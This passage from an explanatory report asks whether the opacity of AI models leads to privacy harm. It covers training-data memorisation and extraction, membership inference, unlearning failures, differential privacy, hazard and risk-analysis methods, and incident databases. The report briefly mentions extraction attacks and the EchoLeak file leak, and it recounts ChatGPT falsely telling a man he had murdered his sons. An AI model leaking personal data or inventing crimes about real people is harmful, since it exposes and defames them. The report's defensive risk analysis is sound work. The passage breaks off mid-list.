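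Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, think guessing explains much more than that. They tested three open multilingual models in 32 languages, giving each the 100 tokens that came before a real email address or phone number in its training data. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed 527 email addresses correctly, or 1.08%. But by their measure, the prompts already contained 90% of the address on average when the model succeeded, compared with 50% when it failed. If a page names Anna Berg and gives a colleague's address at the same company, a model can work out hers. Many of the phone numbers it completed differed by only a digit or two from a fax number in the prompt. When they looked only at prompts that revealed little of the answer, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language.

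This is good evidence that earlier studies overstated how much personal data models like these leak, but it does not show that the models had memorised almost none. Anna Berg's address may be both easy to guess and memorised, and a test that excludes easy cases would miss it. The models were also fairly small, and Nasr and colleagues found that larger ones emit more training data. Hints also cannot explain what GPT-J wrote after a blank header, because the header named nobody.

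Luo and colleagues also tested membership inference, which tries to determine only whether a person's data was in the training set. That fact can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trains a model on the records of its HIV patients, an attacker who learns that someone's record was among them also learns the diagnosis. Most methods rely on the fact that models tend to predict their training text a little better than other text. Eight such methods did hardly better than chance on about 24,500 passages containing email addresses. For now, outsiders seem to have great difficulty telling whether a large language model trained on a particular person's email address. A person who wants to know whether a company used her data without permission faces the same difficulty.

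### Müller's argument from justification

Müller argues that opacity damages privacy protection whether or not anyone extracts anything. He takes the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, as an example of what people reasonably demand. Its protections depend partly on judgments that somebody must be able to justify. A customer who consents to the use of her data judges that the use is acceptable to her, and to justify this she must know at least the main implications of consenting. An analyst who releases a dataset as anonymous judges that nobody can trace it back to individuals, and to justify this he must know what others could derive from the data. Under opacity neither of them knows enough, so her consent is not informed, his guarantee of anonymity has no basis, and protections that rely on either one fail.

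Privacy protection depends only partly on judgments about what a model might reveal. The GDPR lets companies use personal data on several grounds other than consent. A developer can also protect the customer without any such judgment by leaving her tickets out of the training data.

How much someone must know to justify a judgment is also debatable. Müller accepts that full transparency is too much to ask and that the standard should rise with the stakes. Patients take aspirin without knowing how it works, and a customer could likewise consent to the use of her tickets without understanding neural networks if the developer could tell her how likely a leak is. But the chatbot's developer has no reliable figure to give her, partly because the model's opacity forces the developer to rely on tests that cover only the prompts and attacks somebody has thought of.

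The claim that people lack the relevant knowledge is well supported for current language models. Anyone who judged GPT-3.5 Turbo by its ordinary answers would have thought it far more private than it was. Müller also claims that even a perfect expert cannot know what future methods will reveal. This is too strong, because it fails for data and models protected by differential privacy, which he recommends.

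A model can also leak personal data without being opaque. A nearest-neighbour model makes a prediction by finding the most similar cases in its training data, and a person can follow every step. But it stores those cases in full, so anyone who obtains the model obtains every customer's record. Its readability would still help, because the developer would almost certainly notice the records before releasing it.

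### When does a model count as anonymous?

Müller's problem has practical consequences for developers under European law. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, so developers avoid many duties when running a model that counts as anonymous. In September 2024, the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national regulators, whether a model trained on personal data always counts as anonymous.

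The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, and that regulators must decide case by case. Personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if nobody designed the model to reveal it. A model counts as anonymous only if, for every person in its training data, there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators should consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, taking into account cost, time and advances in technology.

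The test concerns what people could realistically obtain, so a passage that would take 10²¹ queries to extract might not count against a model. But the Board also wants regulators to consider people with direct access to the weights, who can obtain data in other ways. A model that anyone can download therefore needs stronger evidence than one that only a company's employees can use.

The developer has to supply this evidence, and opacity makes that hard. The developer cannot show from the weights that a customer's address is not there. It can test the model, but the Board warns that passing tests with well-known attacks "can only be evidence for the resistance to those attacks". GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted the attacks that researchers knew about in early 2023. If the developer's documentation does not convince the regulator, the regulator can conclude that the developer has broken the GDPR's accountability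 rule.

However, the Board does not ask developers to make their models interpretable. It lists measures such as choosing training sources carefully, removing personal data before training, and using techniques like differential privacy. *The Safe Use of Artificial Intelligence*, part of an EU-hosted course for data protection professionals, similarly says that organisations cannot use technical complexity as an excuse for failing to explain or account for what they do with personal data, and have to find ways around it. The course also describes opacity as delaying the discovery of other harms. In one of its invented examples, parents ask a toy manufacturer how its toys process their children's voices, and the company struggles to answer because the algorithms are proprietary and kept secret.

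### False statements about real people

A chatbot can also harm people by inventing things about them. The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and gives people a right to have errors corrected. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It said it could block answers to prompts containing his name, but this would also block accurate information about him.

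In March 2025 noyb filed a more serious complaint with the Norwegian authority. Arve Hjalmar Holmen had asked ChatGPT who he was, and it replied that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. ChatGPT later gained the ability to search the web and stopped producing the story. noyb argued that this was not enough because the false information might still be in the model. Both accounts come from the complainants' side, and a regulator might find that OpenAI had done what the law requires.

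The two cases differ from the leak of a memorised address, where there is something in the model's weights to find and remove. The murder story may never have been stored anywhere. A model trained on a few facts about a man and many crime reports can combine them into a false biography, just as Luo's models combined a name and a company into an email address. The EDPB notes that personal data obtained from a model may be inaccurate because the model has inferred it statistically. A readable model would show engineers how the story came about, but they might find no false record to delete, only general mechanisms that also produce true answers.

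Opacity makes correction harder because OpenAI cannot check whether a change to the model has removed the tendency to make an error or only one instance of it. Model editing might replace a wrong birthday, but the edited models that Liu and colleagues tested could not handle questions containing "not". The most dependable remedy for the person concerned may be a filter outside the model. A filter doesn't require understanding the weights, but it can block answers about other people with the same name.

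### Unlearning

The GDPR also gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. But deleting the support ticket from the company's files does not remove its influence on a model already trained on it. Unlearning is the attempt to remove that influence.

Exact unlearning produces a model that could equally well have come from training without the ticket. Because training involves chance, unlearning must produce every possible model with the same probability as training without the ticket would. The developer can achieve this by deleting the ticket and training again from the start, which needs no interpretability but would be far too expensive for a large language model if one customer a day asked for erasure. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes a method that requires less retraining. The developer divides the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate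 model on each, and combines their answers by vote. To forget a ticket, it retrains only the model trained on it. But each model learns from a twentieth of the data, which can make the answers worse, and companies do not normally build chatbots this way. Even exact unlearning removes only the copies the developer knows about. If the customer's address also appears in a ticket her husband sent, it may remain in the model.

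Approximate unlearning changes the finished model instead. A common approach trains the model to give the unwanted text a lower probability, while continuing to train it on other text to preserve its general abilities. This takes much less computation, but the developer then has to check whether it worked. The obvious test is to ask the model about the customer, but a model can pass while still holding her data. The further training may have weakened only the path from the question to the answer, much as assistant training hid what GPT-3.5 Turbo had memorised.

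Relearning tests try to determine whether unlearning removed facts from a model's weights or only suppressed them. Suppose a developer has made a model unlearn 1,000 unrelated facts. A tester briefly retrains it on 500 of them and then asks about the other 500. Because the facts are unrelated, the model can't infer the second half from the first, so if it knows them again, they must have still been in the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024) ran tests of this kind in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. For facts that models had learned in their original training, retraining on some of the facts recovered 88% of the models' pre-unlearning accuracy on the held-out facts.

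Accidents can have a similar effect. Developers often round a model's weights to fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that models made to unlearn some material while keeping their general abilities retained 21% of it on average, and 83% after their weights were rounded to four bits each. The unlearning had apparently changed the weights so little that many of them rounded to the same values as the original weights.

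An attacker can deliberately exploit this kind of failure only with access to the weights, or at least permission to fine-tune the model. The results therefore matter most for models that anyone can download. They also matter to a company that keeps its weights secret, because its own routine changes to the model could bring back data it had promised to erase.

Opacity contributes more clearly to this harm than to the original leak. If engineers could read the weights, they would see that the data was still there after an apparently successful deletion, and would not tell the customer it was gone. Relearning tests partly make up for this, since they can expose a failed deletion without explaining the model. But passing such a test does not prove that the data is gone, because a different test might still recover it.

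### Differential privacy

A developer who uses differential privacy limits in advance how much any one person's data can affect the model, and so does not need to look for traces of that data afterwards.

Müller describes a simple version for surveys. Suppose a researcher asks people whether they have ever taken illegal drugs. Each person secretly tosses a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they toss again and let the second toss decide whether they say "yes" or "no". Someone who has taken drugs says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who hasn't says it with probability 1/4. A "yes" is therefore only three times as likely from someone who has taken drugs, and anyone who says it can plausibly attribute the answer to the coin. The researcher can still estimate the overall rate. If a share p of people have taken drugs, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. If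 35% say "yes", p is about 20%.

The general definition applies to any random procedure M that takes in data, including the training of a neural network. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in one person's data, and let S be any set of possible outcomes. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε limits how much one person's data can multiply the probability of any outcome, and δ is a small extra allowance. In the coin survey the factor is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is zero. With ε = 1 the factor is e, or about 2.72, so if an outcome has a probability of 1% without the customer's data, including the data can raise it to at most about 2.7% plus δ.

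That outcome could be a positive result from a membership test, which indicates that her data was in the training set. If the test is positive 1% of the time when her data is absent, it can be positive at most about 2.7% of the time when her data is present, so the attacker learns little from a positive result. The outcome could also be the chatbot revealing her address. Without her data, the model has almost no chance of producing a long and unusual address. That probability is still tiny when multiplied by 2.7, so her protection depends mostly on δ. Developers should therefore choose a δ far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data.

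*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016) showed how to train neural networks with differential privacy. At each step, the algorithm calculates how each training example would change the weights and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size. It then adds the changes together and mixes in random noise. The size limit prevents any one example from changing the weights much, and the noise hides the change that each example makes.

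Differentially private training does not require anyone to understand the resulting model, which is as opaque as any other. The guarantee still covers every query to the model, including attacks that nobody has invented yet and attacks that combine its answers with other data. This is the main counterexample to the claim that opacity leads to privacy harm, and to Müller's view that an analyst can never justify a promise about what data will reveal. The analyst's promise is about the training procedure, which the analyst can read and check, and a mathematical proof connects that procedure to the weights. However, differential privacy only limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any outcome, whereas Müller describes it as a guarantee that no method can lead back to an individual's private data.

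The main drawback is lower accuracy. A network that Abadi and colleagues trained to recognise handwritten digits was 98.3% accurate without the noise. With δ at one in 100,000, accuracy fell to 97% for ε = 8, 95% for ε = 2 and 90% for ε = 0.5. The loss is greater for harder tasks. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights that it had trained from scratch with ε at most 2. By Google's assessment, it was about as capable as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. Accuracy tends to fall most on unusual cases, because the algorithm shrinks and blurs the influence of each example, so a few rare examples have little effect on the model.

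A developer can preserve more accuracy by choosing a larger ε, but the guarantee may then be weak. For ε = 8, the factor is about 2,981, so the limit on an outcome that had a 1% chance is far above 100%. The guarantee could still protect an unguessable password, but it would allow a membership test to succeed almost every time.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one person's data. Google's guarantee applies to each stretch of 1,024 tokens separately. If a customer's address appears in five stretches and ε is 1 for each, the overall factor can be as high as e⁵, or about 148. Differential privacy is therefore weakest for information that appears many times in the training data.

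Even a strict differential privacy guarantee does not stop a model from learning general facts and applying them to individuals. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, an insurer may raise a smoker's premium whether or not he took part. Differential privacy would not have prevented ChatGPT from inventing a crime and attributing it to Holmen. It also would not have kept the confidential files from leaking in EchoLeak, because it protects only the training data and Copilot had retrieved the files while answering a question.

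## How do analysts trace a chain from opacity to harm?

Experiments on memorisation, testing and repair each cover one step in the supposed chain from an opaque chatbot to a leaked address. To decide what to fix first, the company running the chatbot also has to know how the steps connect and how much each adds to the danger. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power and aerospace have worked on such problems for decades, and several groups have adapted their methods to AI. These methods are meant for use before anything goes wrong, whereas accident investigators start from a harm that has already happened.

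### Hazard lists

The simplest method starts from a list of things that commonly go wrong. European law on machinery, for example, comes with a list of hazards that machines can pose. Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2023), researchers at the engineering company Siemens, drew up an equivalent list of 24 hazards for AI in *AI Hazard Management*. They define a hazard as an underlying cause of a system's failure to do what its developers intended. Most of the hazards concern neural networks.

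They classify each hazard along three axes. The first is the stage of the system's life at which a team should deal with it: scoping, data collection and preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment, or monitoring and maintenance. The second, which they call the mode, is how to deal with it. Developers can measure a technical hazard, such as a model that fits its training data too closely, and treat it with standard methods. A socio-technical hazard, such as discrimination, also requires a judgement about social values. A procedural hazard is a mistake in how people work, such as picking an unsuitable type of model, and the remedy may be to make the developer record the reasons for the choice. The third axis, the level, helps settle who is responsible. Hazards in the AI software itself are mainly the developer's job, while hazards in the wider application, including its hardware and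 surroundings, also need experts in the field where people will use it.

These five entries bear most directly on the supposed chain from opacity to security and privacy harm:

| No. | Hazard | Stage | Mode | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Inappropriate degree of transparency to end users | Scoping, deployment, monitoring | Procedural | Application |
| 10 | Harming users' data privacy | Data collection and preparation | Socio-technical | System |
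| 12 | Data poisoning | Data collection and preparation | Technical | System |
| 18 | Lack of explainability | Modelling | Socio-technical | System |
| 19 | Unreliability in corner cases | Modelling | Technical | System |

Under hazard 18, Schnitzer and colleagues write that opacity can hide shortcomings in the data or the model from developers, and so make the system perform worse and less safely. They do not specify which shortcomings, and their list does not link hazard 18 to data poisoning, privacy or any other hazard. Readers have to work out for themselves whether one hazard makes another worse. The stages do give a hint, since they place poisoning and privacy problems in the data, before there is a trained model that could be opaque.

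At each stage, the team follows a cycle of three steps. It first lists the hazards that can arise at that stage and discards those that do not matter for the application, with a written reason for each. It then assesses the rest, choosing a measure and an acceptable limit for each one. Finally, it treats the hazards that exceed their limits and measures them again. The cycle ends when every hazard is within its limit or when the team decides that this is impossible, in which case the developer has to add other safeguards. Interactions between hazards come up only during treatment, because a remedy for one can aggravate another. For example, making a model less sensitive to small disturbances in its input can lower its overall accuracy. The team cannot tell from such a side effect whether the original hazards cause one another.

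Schnitzer and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a neural network for detecting a type of ground fault in power grids. Such faults can start wildfires and are hard even for specialists to identify. The network analyzes voltage and current measurements and alerts a person, who decides what to do. The researchers simulated the process by interviewing the lead data scientist and a power grid expert for four hours in total, and they report the results for four hazards. They ruled out discriminatory bias because the data contained only electrical measurements. For robustness, they judged a deliberate attack extremely unlikely and proposed testing the network on artificially disturbed data. To catch data drift, a gradual change in the inputs after launch, they proposed regularly comparing new measurements with the training data.

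The fourth hazard, transparency to end users, is the one in the case study closest to opacity. The network is a black box, and acting on its output could mean shutting down the grid, so the researchers decided that operators needed more information. Their remedy was a dashboard that shows each reported fault with the input data that led to it. This could help an operator notice a broken sensor, but it doesn't explain why the network reported a fault from those measurements, and it would be of little use to a developer looking for a hidden flaw. The case study does not work through hazard 18 itself. The whole exercise was an interview, so it is evidence that a team can follow the procedure, but it didn't measure whether the procedure makes a system safer.

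### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

To follow a cascade, an analyst needs a method that records connections. The best known is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and her colleague Thomas developed from a theory of accidents Leveson had published in the early 2000s. Leveson argued that accidents can come from the way people, software and machinery interact, even when every part works as designed, and that older methods miss these accidents because they treat an accident as a series of broken components and human errors. Analysts using STPA therefore look for places where someone or something has inadequate control.

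It has four steps, which the company with the chatbot could go through as follows.

1. The analyst decides which losses to prevent, such as the loss of a customer's privacy, and draws a boundary around the part of the system that somebody can control. Within that boundary she lists hazards, the conditions that could lead to a loss. One is that the training data contains customers' addresses.
2. She draws a diagram of who controls what. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a program. Commands run down the page from each controller to the thing it controls, and feedback runs back up. The company's engineers control the model by training it, and their feedback is the test results.
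3. She asks how each command could be unsafe. It might be missing or wrong, it might come too early, too late or out of order, or it might go on too long or stop too soon. The engineers might not filter the tickets at all, for example, or might filter them only after the training has begun.
4. She looks for circumstances in which somebody would do this, called loss scenarios. Perhaps the engineers believe that another team has already removed the addresses, and no one has told them otherwise. Each scenario then suggests a safety requirement, such as a check on the data before training.

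*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA to AI, and its guideline helps show where opacity fits in. A controller needs a goal, a set of possible actions, current information about the thing it controls, and an understanding of how that thing works. The chatbot's engineers have the goal of preventing leaks and can act by retraining the model or filtering its replies. But opacity leaves them with poor information, because tests reveal little about what the weights contain, and a poor understanding, because they don't know how retraining will change the model's other behaviour. An analyst can use the diagram to trace these gaps to a particular decision, such as approving the launch, and from there to the customer whose address is leaked.

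### The sepsis warning

Rismani and colleagues developed Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE), their version of STPA, through three case studies. These covered image generators that artists use for storyboards, a learning algorithm meant to set insulin doses for people with diabetes, and a program at a Dutch hospital that estimates a premature baby's risk of late-onset sepsis, a dangerous infection. The symptoms of sepsis resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests often confirm it only when it is well advanced. So doctors often prescribe antibiotics on suspicion, which can harm babies who don't need them. The program is supposed to tell doctors when to test earlier.

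The program's place in the control diagram depends on the hospital's rules. If doctors can ignore an alarm, they are in control and the alarm is only feedback. If the hospital requires them to act on it, the program belongs above them because it constrains what they do. Rismani and colleagues drew both versions. They identified twelve unsafe control actions in clinical use, including a late alarm and a doctor's failure to order a blood test. In one of the loss scenarios, a doctor doesn't understand why the alarm sounded and orders the wrong test. Someone who audited the program alone might find its accuracy acceptable and miss this danger.

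One of the hazards in developing the program is a model that is not interpretable. The main text links this hazard to two losses, the death or injury of a baby and damage to the doctor's reputation. The table in the supplement adds a fifth loss, quality, and links the hazard to life or health, time, reputation and quality, but not to patient privacy. Privacy losses there come from a dataset that breaks the privacy rules and from a failure to evaluate the model properly for privacy and fairness. The guideline's teaching example follows the same pattern. It concerns COMPAS, a program that estimates for a judge how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Developers who do not understand its predictions endanger justice and the company's reputation. The danger to privacy comes from improperly anonymised data.

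This is only weak evidence that opacity and privacy are unconnected. The analysts marked each entry in these tables "true" or "false" by judgement, after reading about the project and talking to people who worked on it. Their two accounts of the same hazard disagree on which losses it threatens. The sepsis program produces alarms, which are unlikely to contain another patient's record. Analysts who studied a chatbot trained on support tickets might well link opacity to privacy.

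The links the analysts did draw, from opacity to the other losses, are also predictions. The program is a linear regression, which adds up weighted measurements, so a person can read it. At the time of the analysis it was running in "shadow mode", making predictions that doctors did not use in their diagnoses. Nobody had observed a baby come to harm because a doctor or developer could not interpret the program. The analysts had identified something that could go wrong if the team chose a less readable model.

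### Drawing a boundary around an uninspectable model

The first step of STPA is to draw a boundary around things that somebody can control, which is hard when the most important component is a model that nobody understands. The developers Rismani and colleagues consulted could choose the data, model type and evaluation method, but they had little insight into what a model learned from these choices and little control over it. Analysts using PHASE therefore draw boundaries around the processes of making and using a model. The sepsis case had three boundaries, one each for preparing the data, developing the model and using it in the clinic.

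The image generators were harder because people can use them for almost anything. A boundary around "use of the demo" would have been too vague to show whether anyone could control a given hazard, so Rismani and colleagues drew it around making and sharing one particular output, such as a storyboard for a video. Within that boundary, people can control hazards at several points, including the artist's prompt, the filters that block certain images, and the decision to publish. Drawing a boundary is similarly difficult for every general-purpose model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that most standards for managing AI risk predate such models and assume a system with a narrow purpose.

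PHASE also adds a type of loss scenario that traditional STPA does not usually cover, in which safeguards no longer fit because developers have retrained or updated a model, or people have found new uses for it. An example would be a repaired chatbot that starts leaking again after its next round of training.

These boundaries are sensible, since a company cannot manage what it has no means of influencing, but they also bias the results. If the analyst divides the system into the places where people already have control, most of her safety requirements will apply to those places and call for things like cleaner data, better filters and clearer instructions. She will rarely conclude that somebody should investigate what happens inside the model, even where that would help most. So if such an analysis recommends ordinary safeguards, that is not independent evidence that interpretability is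 unnecessary.

PHASE also depends heavily on who applies it. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that several analysts with different backgrounds work on the same system and compare results. So far the only support for the method is their own three case studies and pilot sessions, including one with graduate students.

### Cascades in teams of people and AI

People's reactions to an opaque model can also start a chain of problems. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) reviews research from medicine, journalism, education, management and defence, and combines it into a framework for how problems spread when people work with AI. Opacity is one of several triggers in the framework, along with the system's autonomy, reliability and speed, the complexity of the task, and the user's expertise and workload. These triggers lead to six groups of problems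 that aggravate one another: misplaced trust, mental overload, unclear responsibility, loss of skill, conflicting goals, and anxiety about AI.

Suppose the chatbot only drafts replies, and an employee checks them before they go out. She can't see why a draft contains a particular address, so she looks up each one by hand. After a few hundred, she gets tired and starts approving anything that reads well. Over the following months she gets out of practice at handling complaints herself, so she relies on the drafts more and is less likely to notice a bad one. By then it may also be unclear whether she or the developer is responsible for a mistake. If several AI agents pass work to one another before she sees it, an early error can affect every later step.

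The model also includes a case where a remedy for opacity backfires. Detailed explanations of an AI system's output give people more to read, and an overloaded person may accept the recommendation without thinking about it. A long explanation of each draft could therefore lead the employee to approve more bad replies.

Ahmed and colleagues based the links in their model on published studies, but they say that the strength and direction of the relationships "remain largely untested". The uncertain direction is a problem because overload may make people trust a system too much, but trusting it too much may also lead people to take on more work than they can check. The model ends in poor team performance and reduced well-being, so anyone applying it to a leaked address has to add the step leading to the leak and find evidence for it. Because opacity appears alongside many other triggers, the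 model also does not show how much harm would remain if the AI were easy to understand.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

A diagram can show that a chain of events is possible without showing whether it is likely enough to worry about. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for risks that involve feedback loops and unexpected interactions, and traditional techniques for risks that unfold in a straight line. For straight-line risks, analysts can also estimate probabilities.

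Probabilistic risk assessment became prominent in aerospace during the Apollo programme and is now common in the nuclear industry. Analysts of a nuclear plant might start with an event such as a burst pipe, list the safeguards that should then respond, and estimate how likely each is to fail. Some combinations of failures would damage the reactor core. The analysts add up the probabilities of those combinations to get an overall risk, and they can calculate which safeguard is most worth improving.

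Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why this is difficult for modern AI. A power grid analyst can find out how often transformers and circuit breakers fail, and combine the figures according to how the parts are connected. A neural network doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates. There is also little history to go on, and the next update may change the model's behaviour. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to give broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities, and to record the assumptions behind each estimate. To judge the risk that a system will gain access to sensitive information, for example, an assessor would list the ways it could do so in theory, then use test results to see which of them work.

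Opacity may contribute to harm by making a leak more likely. Separately, it makes every estimate about the model less certain, including estimates of faults that opacity did not cause. It would be a mistake to count this uncertainty as evidence of danger, because a chatbot whose leak rate is unknown may rarely leak.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compared five fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance. All five combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. Touzet and colleagues think AI needs both too, but that opacity hinders the guarantees.

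### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a company is about to release a support chatbot. The probability that the model holds private records is 0.10. If it does, testing misses them with probability 0.6. If testing misses them, the probability that somebody sends a query that reveals one is 0.3. If that happens, the company's response fails, and somebody comes to harm, with probability 0.5. The probability of harm is the product of the four figures:

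0.10 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.009.

About nine in 1,000 such chatbots would cause harm in this way. The company can compare two remedies. Interpretability tools might help testers find the records and engineers remove them, so that testing misses the records with probability 0.3 and the response fails with probability 0.2. Or the company could leave the model unchanged and restrict where its output goes, so that only a tenth of the replies containing private records can reach outsiders.

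| | Holds records | Testing misses them | Revealing query | Response fails | Share that can reach outsiders | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.009 |
| Interpretability tools | 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.0018 |
| Restricted output | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0009 |

On these figures, interpretability reduces the risk to a fifth and the restriction reduces it to a tenth. The restriction works just as well on a model that nobody understands. Because the total risk is the product of the probabilities at each step, a tenfold reduction at any step has the same effect. Filtering the tickets before training would therefore reduce the risk as much as the restriction does if it removed nine in ten of the cases where a model holds private records.

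The ranking depends on numbers that nobody has measured. If interpretability tools reduced the chance of a failed response to 0.05 instead of 0.2, the risk would fall to 0.00045 and they would be the better choice. The total is even less certain. If the company knew only that the four original figures lay in the ranges 0.03–0.3, 0.4–0.8, 0.1–0.9 and 0.3–0.7, the probability of harm could be anything from about 0.0004 to 0.15. The benefit of the restriction is easier to state, since it cuts the risk to a tenth, provided that the restriction works. To state the benefit of interpretability, the company needs two more estimates, one for testers and one for engineers who can read the model.

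### When opacity affects two steps at once

The multiplication is correct only if each figure takes the earlier steps into account. The 0.5 has to be the chance that the response fails when testing has already missed the chatbot's records. An analyst who lacks that figure may use the average for all chatbots instead, which gives too low a result if the same thing causes both failures.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several components. If two backup pumps each fail one time in a hundred, both will fail together one time in 10,000 only if their failures are independent. Failures of pumps in the same basement are not independent, because a single flood can stop both. Touzet and colleagues say that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

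Opacity could cause both failures, like the flood. If testers can't interpret a model, engineers can't either, so the chatbots whose faults escape notice may be the same ones whose faults are hard to repair. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all chatbots are hard to interpret and half are easier. For the hard ones, testing misses the records with probability 0.9 and the response fails with probability 0.8. For the easier ones, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. The averages are 0.6 and 0.5, as in the first calculation. But the probability of both failures is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in the first group and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 in the second, which averages 0.39. Multiplying the two averages gives only 0.30. The probability of harm is therefore 0.10 × 0.3 × 0.39 = 0.0117, which is 30% higher than the 0.009 in the table.

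A Bayesian network, one of the techniques that Touzet and colleagues review, keeps track of such connections. It is a diagram in which each node stands for something that may or may not be true, and arrows run to it from the things that influence it. Each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of those influences. In this example, one node represents whether the chatbot is hard to interpret, and arrows run from it to "testing misses the records" and "response fails". Let O stand for how hard the chatbot is to interpret, R for holding records, M for a missed record, Q for a revealing query and F for a failed response. The network calculates

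P(harm) = Σ P(O) × P(R) × P(M | O) × P(Q) × P(F | O),

where the sum runs over the two kinds of chatbot and M already assumes that there are records to miss. The hard kind contributes 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0108 and the easier kind 0.0009, which together make 0.0117.

An analyst can also use the network to reason backwards from what has happened. If testing has missed a record, the probability that the chatbot is of the hard kind rises from 50% to 75%, because most missed records are in that group. The probability that the response will fail then rises from 50% to 65%. If the chatbot has then harmed somebody, the probability that it is of the hard kind is 0.0108/0.0117, or about 92%.

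This can change which remedy looks best. A company that knows its own chatbot is hard to interpret should start from that group's risk, which is 0.10 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0216. Restricting the output would reduce this to 0.00216, and making the model as readable as the easier kind would reduce it slightly further, to 0.0018. The averages left out most of the benefit interpretability could bring this company. A regulator choosing one remedy for all chatbots would still do better with the restriction, which gives an average risk of 0.00117.

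An analyst who knows only the averages, and not how the two failures are related, can still set limits on the probability of harm. The probability that both failures happen together is at most 0.5, the probability of the rarer one, and at least 0.1, because 0.6 and 0.5 add up to 0.1 more than 1. With the other two figures unchanged, the probability of harm lies between 0.003 and 0.015.

### Which links have people measured?

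The arrows in a Bayesian network are assumptions that the calculation doesn't test. Suppose haste, rather than opacity, causes both missed records and failed responses. A company that rushes its product to market may test carelessly and also respond badly when something goes wrong. If half of all companies are in a rush and the other figures stay the same, the two failures will occur together just as often as before, and the calculation will again give 0.0117. Analysts therefore can't distinguish haste from opacity using only records of how often the failures coincide. But if haste is the cause, making the models readable would achieve little, because a company in a hurry might never look at them.

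Researchers have measured parts of the chatbot's chain. Extraction attacks have shown that a model can hold private records and that testing can miss them, and relearning tests have shown that attempts to remove information can fail. The company could use its own logs to estimate how often ordinary customers send queries that reveal private records, but an attacker's behaviour would be much harder to predict.

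But these measurements show how often things go wrong with opaque models, without a readable version of the same model for comparison. The worked example assumes that opacity raises the probability of missing a record from 0.3 to 0.6 and the probability of a failed response from 0.2 to 0.5. To measure these effects, researchers could give several teams the same model with the same planted fault, let only some of the teams use tools for interpreting its internal workings, and count how often each group finds and removes the fault. The teams would need equal time and skill so that the effects of haste or inexperience are not mistaken for effects of opacity.

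## How often do incident records and experts name opacity as a cause?

Several organisations collect reports of AI systems going wrong and sort them by type. Counting these reports would take less time and money than an experiment with several teams of engineers, but it can't give a trustworthy figure for how often opacity contributes to harm. One of the labels in use seems made for recording this, but the sorting relies mostly on news stories, and a story about a leaked address rarely covers what the company's engineers could or couldn't tell from the model. Surveys ask experts for their judgment instead, and the experts disagree about whether opacity is a danger in its own right.

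### How the collections gather cases

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, and most of them are press articles. Its editors check that each report describes an event in which an AI system allegedly harmed someone, or nearly did, and they group all reports of the same event into a single incident. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor uses software to scan the news for articles about AI incidents and hazards, and groups those that seem to concern the same event. Both collections tend to miss faults that never reach the press, and they grow faster when journalists take more interest in AI, whether or not the systems have become more dangerous.

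MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to categorize incidents already in the AI Incident Database and adds no new ones. The categories come from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, which lists risks that people have written about, not incidents.

*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) compiles 1,725 entries from 74 published lists of AI risks that met its criteria. Its authors could sort 1,506 of the entries (87%) into 24 categories. The rest were too vague or didn't fit their definition of a risk. The number of entries in a category shows how often the writers of such lists thought a risk worth including. It doesn't measure how dangerous the risk is, since ten lists with the same sentence about black boxes would add ten entries. Only 7% of the documents mention risks from several AI systems interacting, but Slattery and colleagues take this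 as a sign that future lists may need to cover more, not that the risk is small.

### What the transparency label covers

The supposed chain from opacity to harm is spread over at least four of the 24 categories:

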